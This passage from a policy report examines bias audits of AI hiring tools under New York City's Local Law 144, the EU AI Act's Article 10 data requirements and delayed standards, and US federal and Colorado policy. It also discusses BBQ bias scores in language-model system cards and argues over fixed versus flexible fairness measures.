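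In 53% of audits, at least one reported ratio was below 0.8, always for a racial group or a combination of race and sex. This is compatible with an earlier finding by Wright and colleagues, cited by Gerchick and colleagues, that 96% of 386 published ratios were above 0.8, because a single audit can report many ratios. An audit that covers both sexes, seven racial categories and their 14 combinations reports 23. If each had a 4% chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, about 61% of such audits would contain at least one ratio below 0.8. Some of these groups are small, so some of the low ratios are probably due to chance.

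Auditors may also leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and they often did so for Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander, American Indian and Alaska Native applicants.

### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for far more people than it was recorded for. The law requires auditors to state how many people they left out for this reason. Gerchick and colleagues used that number to calculate how far each result could be from the truth. If x people are missing from the calculation and all of them belong to one group, that group's selection rate must lie between

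lowest = selected ÷ (applicants + x)

highest = (selected + x) ÷ (applicants + x)

Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 people in group A and 90 of 200 in group B, which gives an impact ratio of 0.90. Another 100 applicants did not state their race. If they all belong to group B, that group's selection rate could be from 30% to 63%, and the ratio from 0.60 to 1.27, depending on how many of the 100 were selected.

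By this method, the true values of 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to a single group. When they assumed that the missing people had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure dropped to 28%. The lower figure is more plausible, although people who decline to state their race may differ from those who do.

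A small change in the law would narrow these ranges by requiring audits to include how many of the 100 people the tool selected. The employer knows this number even without knowing their race. If it were 50, group B's rate would lie between 90 ÷ 250, or 36%, and 140 ÷ 250, or 56%. With group A's rate unchanged, the ratio would lie between 0.72 and 1.12.

Some auditors and vendors still drew confident conclusions from such data. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the published version of the audit didn't report how many applicants were in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by this auditor that recorded a failure.

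### Weak enforcement

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcing the law. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews.

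RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports that the Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, whereas the department had found one. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. This is a serious weakness, because an employer that ignores the law completely is harder to catch than one that publishes a poor audit.

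Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. They write for DCI Consulting, which stands to gain business from stricter enforcement and produced a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

Better enforcement would produce more audits, but it wouldn't make them more informative. Many of the faults above, including pooled records and cut-offs that employers don't use, appear in audits that follow the rules.

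### What the EU's AI Act asks of data

The AI Act treats certain uses of AI as high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Article 10 sets standards for the data that developers use to train and test systems for these uses. The table pairs the article's main requirements, from the European Commission's *Article 10* page, with checks that a developer of a hiring tool could make.

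| Requirement in Article 10 | A possible check for a hiring tool |
|---|---|
| State the assumptions about what the data measure | Do past hiring decisions show who was qualified, or only whom managers preferred? |
| Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, with suitable statistical properties for the people affected | Do the test records include enough people from each group that will apply? |
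| Take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting | Do the records come from the regions and jobs where clients will use the tool? |
| Examine the data for biases likely to cause prohibited discrimination | Do labels, missing information or selection rates differ between groups? |
| Take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases | Does the debiased tool do better than the original on the same cases? |
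| Identify gaps in the data and how to address them | Which groups are too small to test? |

The requirements address several weaknesses of curated datasets. A developer that tested a tool for German employers only on Adult, a dataset of 1994 US census data, would struggle to show that the data reflected the setting of use. Article 10 also allows a developer to meet the standards with a combination of datasets, so the developer could measure error rates on a balanced set and selection rates on a natural sample.

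Article 10 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify a fairness definition, an acceptable gap between groups or a minimum sample size. It also regulates the data more closely than the system's decisions, but a model can treat groups unequally even when its data are representative. If a high-risk system doesn't involve training a model, the requirements apply only to the data used to test it.

A developer can't easily check for racial bias without knowing people's race, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, widened an existing exception for bias checks and moved it to a new Article 4a. The article lets developers of high-risk systems use such sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It also lets organisations that use these systems, and developers of other AI systems, do the same,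 but doesn't require them to check for bias.

The developer may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, are inadequate for the purpose. It must pseudonymise the sensitive data, control who sees them, prevent other parties from accessing them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. These rules protect applicants, but they make some of the tests in the previous section harder. A vendor may be unable to share records of race with an outside auditor, and it may have to collect them again to monitor the tool after release.

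### A later start and an unfinished standard

The July amendment postponed the high-risk rules for hiring tools from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the rules now apply from August 2, 2028. Article 4a already applies, so that developers can begin checking for bias before they have to.

The high-risk rules apply to hiring tools put on the market before December 2, 2027 only if the vendor significantly changes their design after that date. Developers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change. A private employer could therefore keep using an old screening tool that nobody has tested under Article 10, while a new and possibly fairer tool has to meet the full requirements.

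The European Union gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. These standards matter because Article 10 leaves so much unspecified. If a developer follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the system meets the corresponding legal requirements. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the authorities then bear the burden of showing otherwise. The bias tests in a listed standard are therefore likely to become the usual ones.

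The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported in February that experts had reviewed the draft in January and planned to send it to the Commission by June 15, before opening it to public comment. The European standards bodies had hoped to have the AI Act's key standards available by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). DIN, the German standards body, lists an English version dated November 2026 as a draft standard on its project page, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

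After a draft appears, national standards bodies vote on it. Once the final version is published, the Commission checks it against the Act before listing it. A related draft on quality management attracted 1,288 comments and failed to win enough support in its public enquiry, which closed in January 2026.

The draft covers bias in data and bias from design choices, such as the choice of algorithm. It includes bias that is "unwanted" by the developer and the organisation using the system, judged by their own specification. Under this wording, if a specification asks for people who resemble past hires, a vendor might argue that a preference for men is simply what the specification produces. Article 10 limits that argument by requiring the developer to look for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, whether or not anyone wanted them.

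### US federal policy and Colorado

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, making it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and directing agencies to give its enforcement low priority. In September 2025, the Associated Press reported that the EEOC would close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its regulations on discrimination in federally funded programmes. Its June 2026 opinion on the Uniform Guidelines continued this policy.

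The order didn't cancel New York City's law, and applicants can still sue employers under Title VII. But the loss of federal investigations matters because private lawsuits depend on applicants, who rarely know that a tool rejected them, let alone how it treated everyone else.

Colorado took a different approach from New York City. Its AI law, as passed in 2024, required developers and users of high-risk systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful unequal effects, but it named no fairness measure. In August 2025, the legislature postponed the law from February to June 30, 2026. A second executive order, in December 2025, criticised the law on the grounds that it might force AI models to produce false results. Summaries of the 2024 version may be out of date, so employers in Colorado are safer checking the text now in force.

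### What developers of language models publish

The New York and EU rules apply to the hiring tool, which may be built on another company's language model. Under the amended AI Act, a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the system's developer the information and technical access needed to comply. Until that rule applies in December 2027, a small vendor may have little information about the model except its system card, a report on capabilities and safety tests that the model's developer publishes with it.

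In 2025, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 both included results from BBQ, a question-answering benchmark that Parrish and colleagues introduced in 2022. Each BBQ question describes two people from different groups, and the model must say which one fits some description. In the ambiguous version, the text doesn't contain the answer, so the model should reply that it can't tell. In the other version, the text gives the answer, which may contradict a stereotype.

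For ambiguous questions, the bias score is

bias score = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped share − 1)

The stereotyped share is the proportion of answers that match the stereotype, among answers that pick one of the two people. A score of 0 means no measured bias, and 1 means the model always picks the stereotyped answer.

Suppose a model correctly answers "can't tell" to 98% of the ambiguous questions but picks the stereotyped person in 90% of the rest. Its score is 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016, which looks almost perfect because the model has learned to avoid choosing when it lacks information. But an employer with five interviews to offer needs the model to choose, and the score is weak evidence of whom it would pick.

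BBQ is still useful for spotting a model that readily applies stereotypes, and anyone with access to the model can repeat the test. But Lum and colleagues found that similar simple bias tests didn't identify which model was least biased in realistic writing tasks. A vendor reading a newer model's card should look for tests in which the model makes decisions about people, and check whether the prompts resemble the vendor's own. If the card has no such tests, the vendor should still run its own, even if the model scored well.

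### Fixed measures and flexible duties

The strongest argument for a fixed measure is that outsiders can check it. Gerchick and colleagues could compare 116 audits because the law prescribed the calculation. They found that some selection rates didn't match the counts in the same table, and that 54% of audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate as the law requires. Such errors would be much harder to find if each developer had chosen its own measure. The AI Act requires developers to prepare technical documentation for authorities, but a rejected applicant has no comparable table to read.

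Fixed measures are also easier to game. Gerchick and colleagues cite concerns about "discrimination-hacking", which means choosing the data or model that gives the most flattering figures. A vendor can improve its published ratio by adding clients with smaller gaps to the pool, even though applicants at the original clients are treated no better. A flexible duty such as Article 10 lets a regulator object that the test data don't represent the people affected, but it also lets a developer choose a definition of fairness that its product already meets, unless a standard or a regulator prevents this.

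New York City's experience suggests that the choice of data weakens bias audits more than the choice of formula does. The impact ratio is a crude measure, but it would be far more informative if employers had to calculate it for each job, from their own applicants, at the cut-off they use. Small employers would often have too few applicants for a reliable result, which is the best reason to let employers pool their data. They could publish the pooled ratio alongside their own counts to show how much of the evidence came from elsewhere.

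Gerchick and colleagues also recommend a public archive of audits in a standard format, with the tool's version number and the dates of the data. Some employers and auditors now replace an old audit with a new one at the same web address. An archive would let researchers compare successive versions of a tool and see whether a gap had closed or the auditor had used different data.
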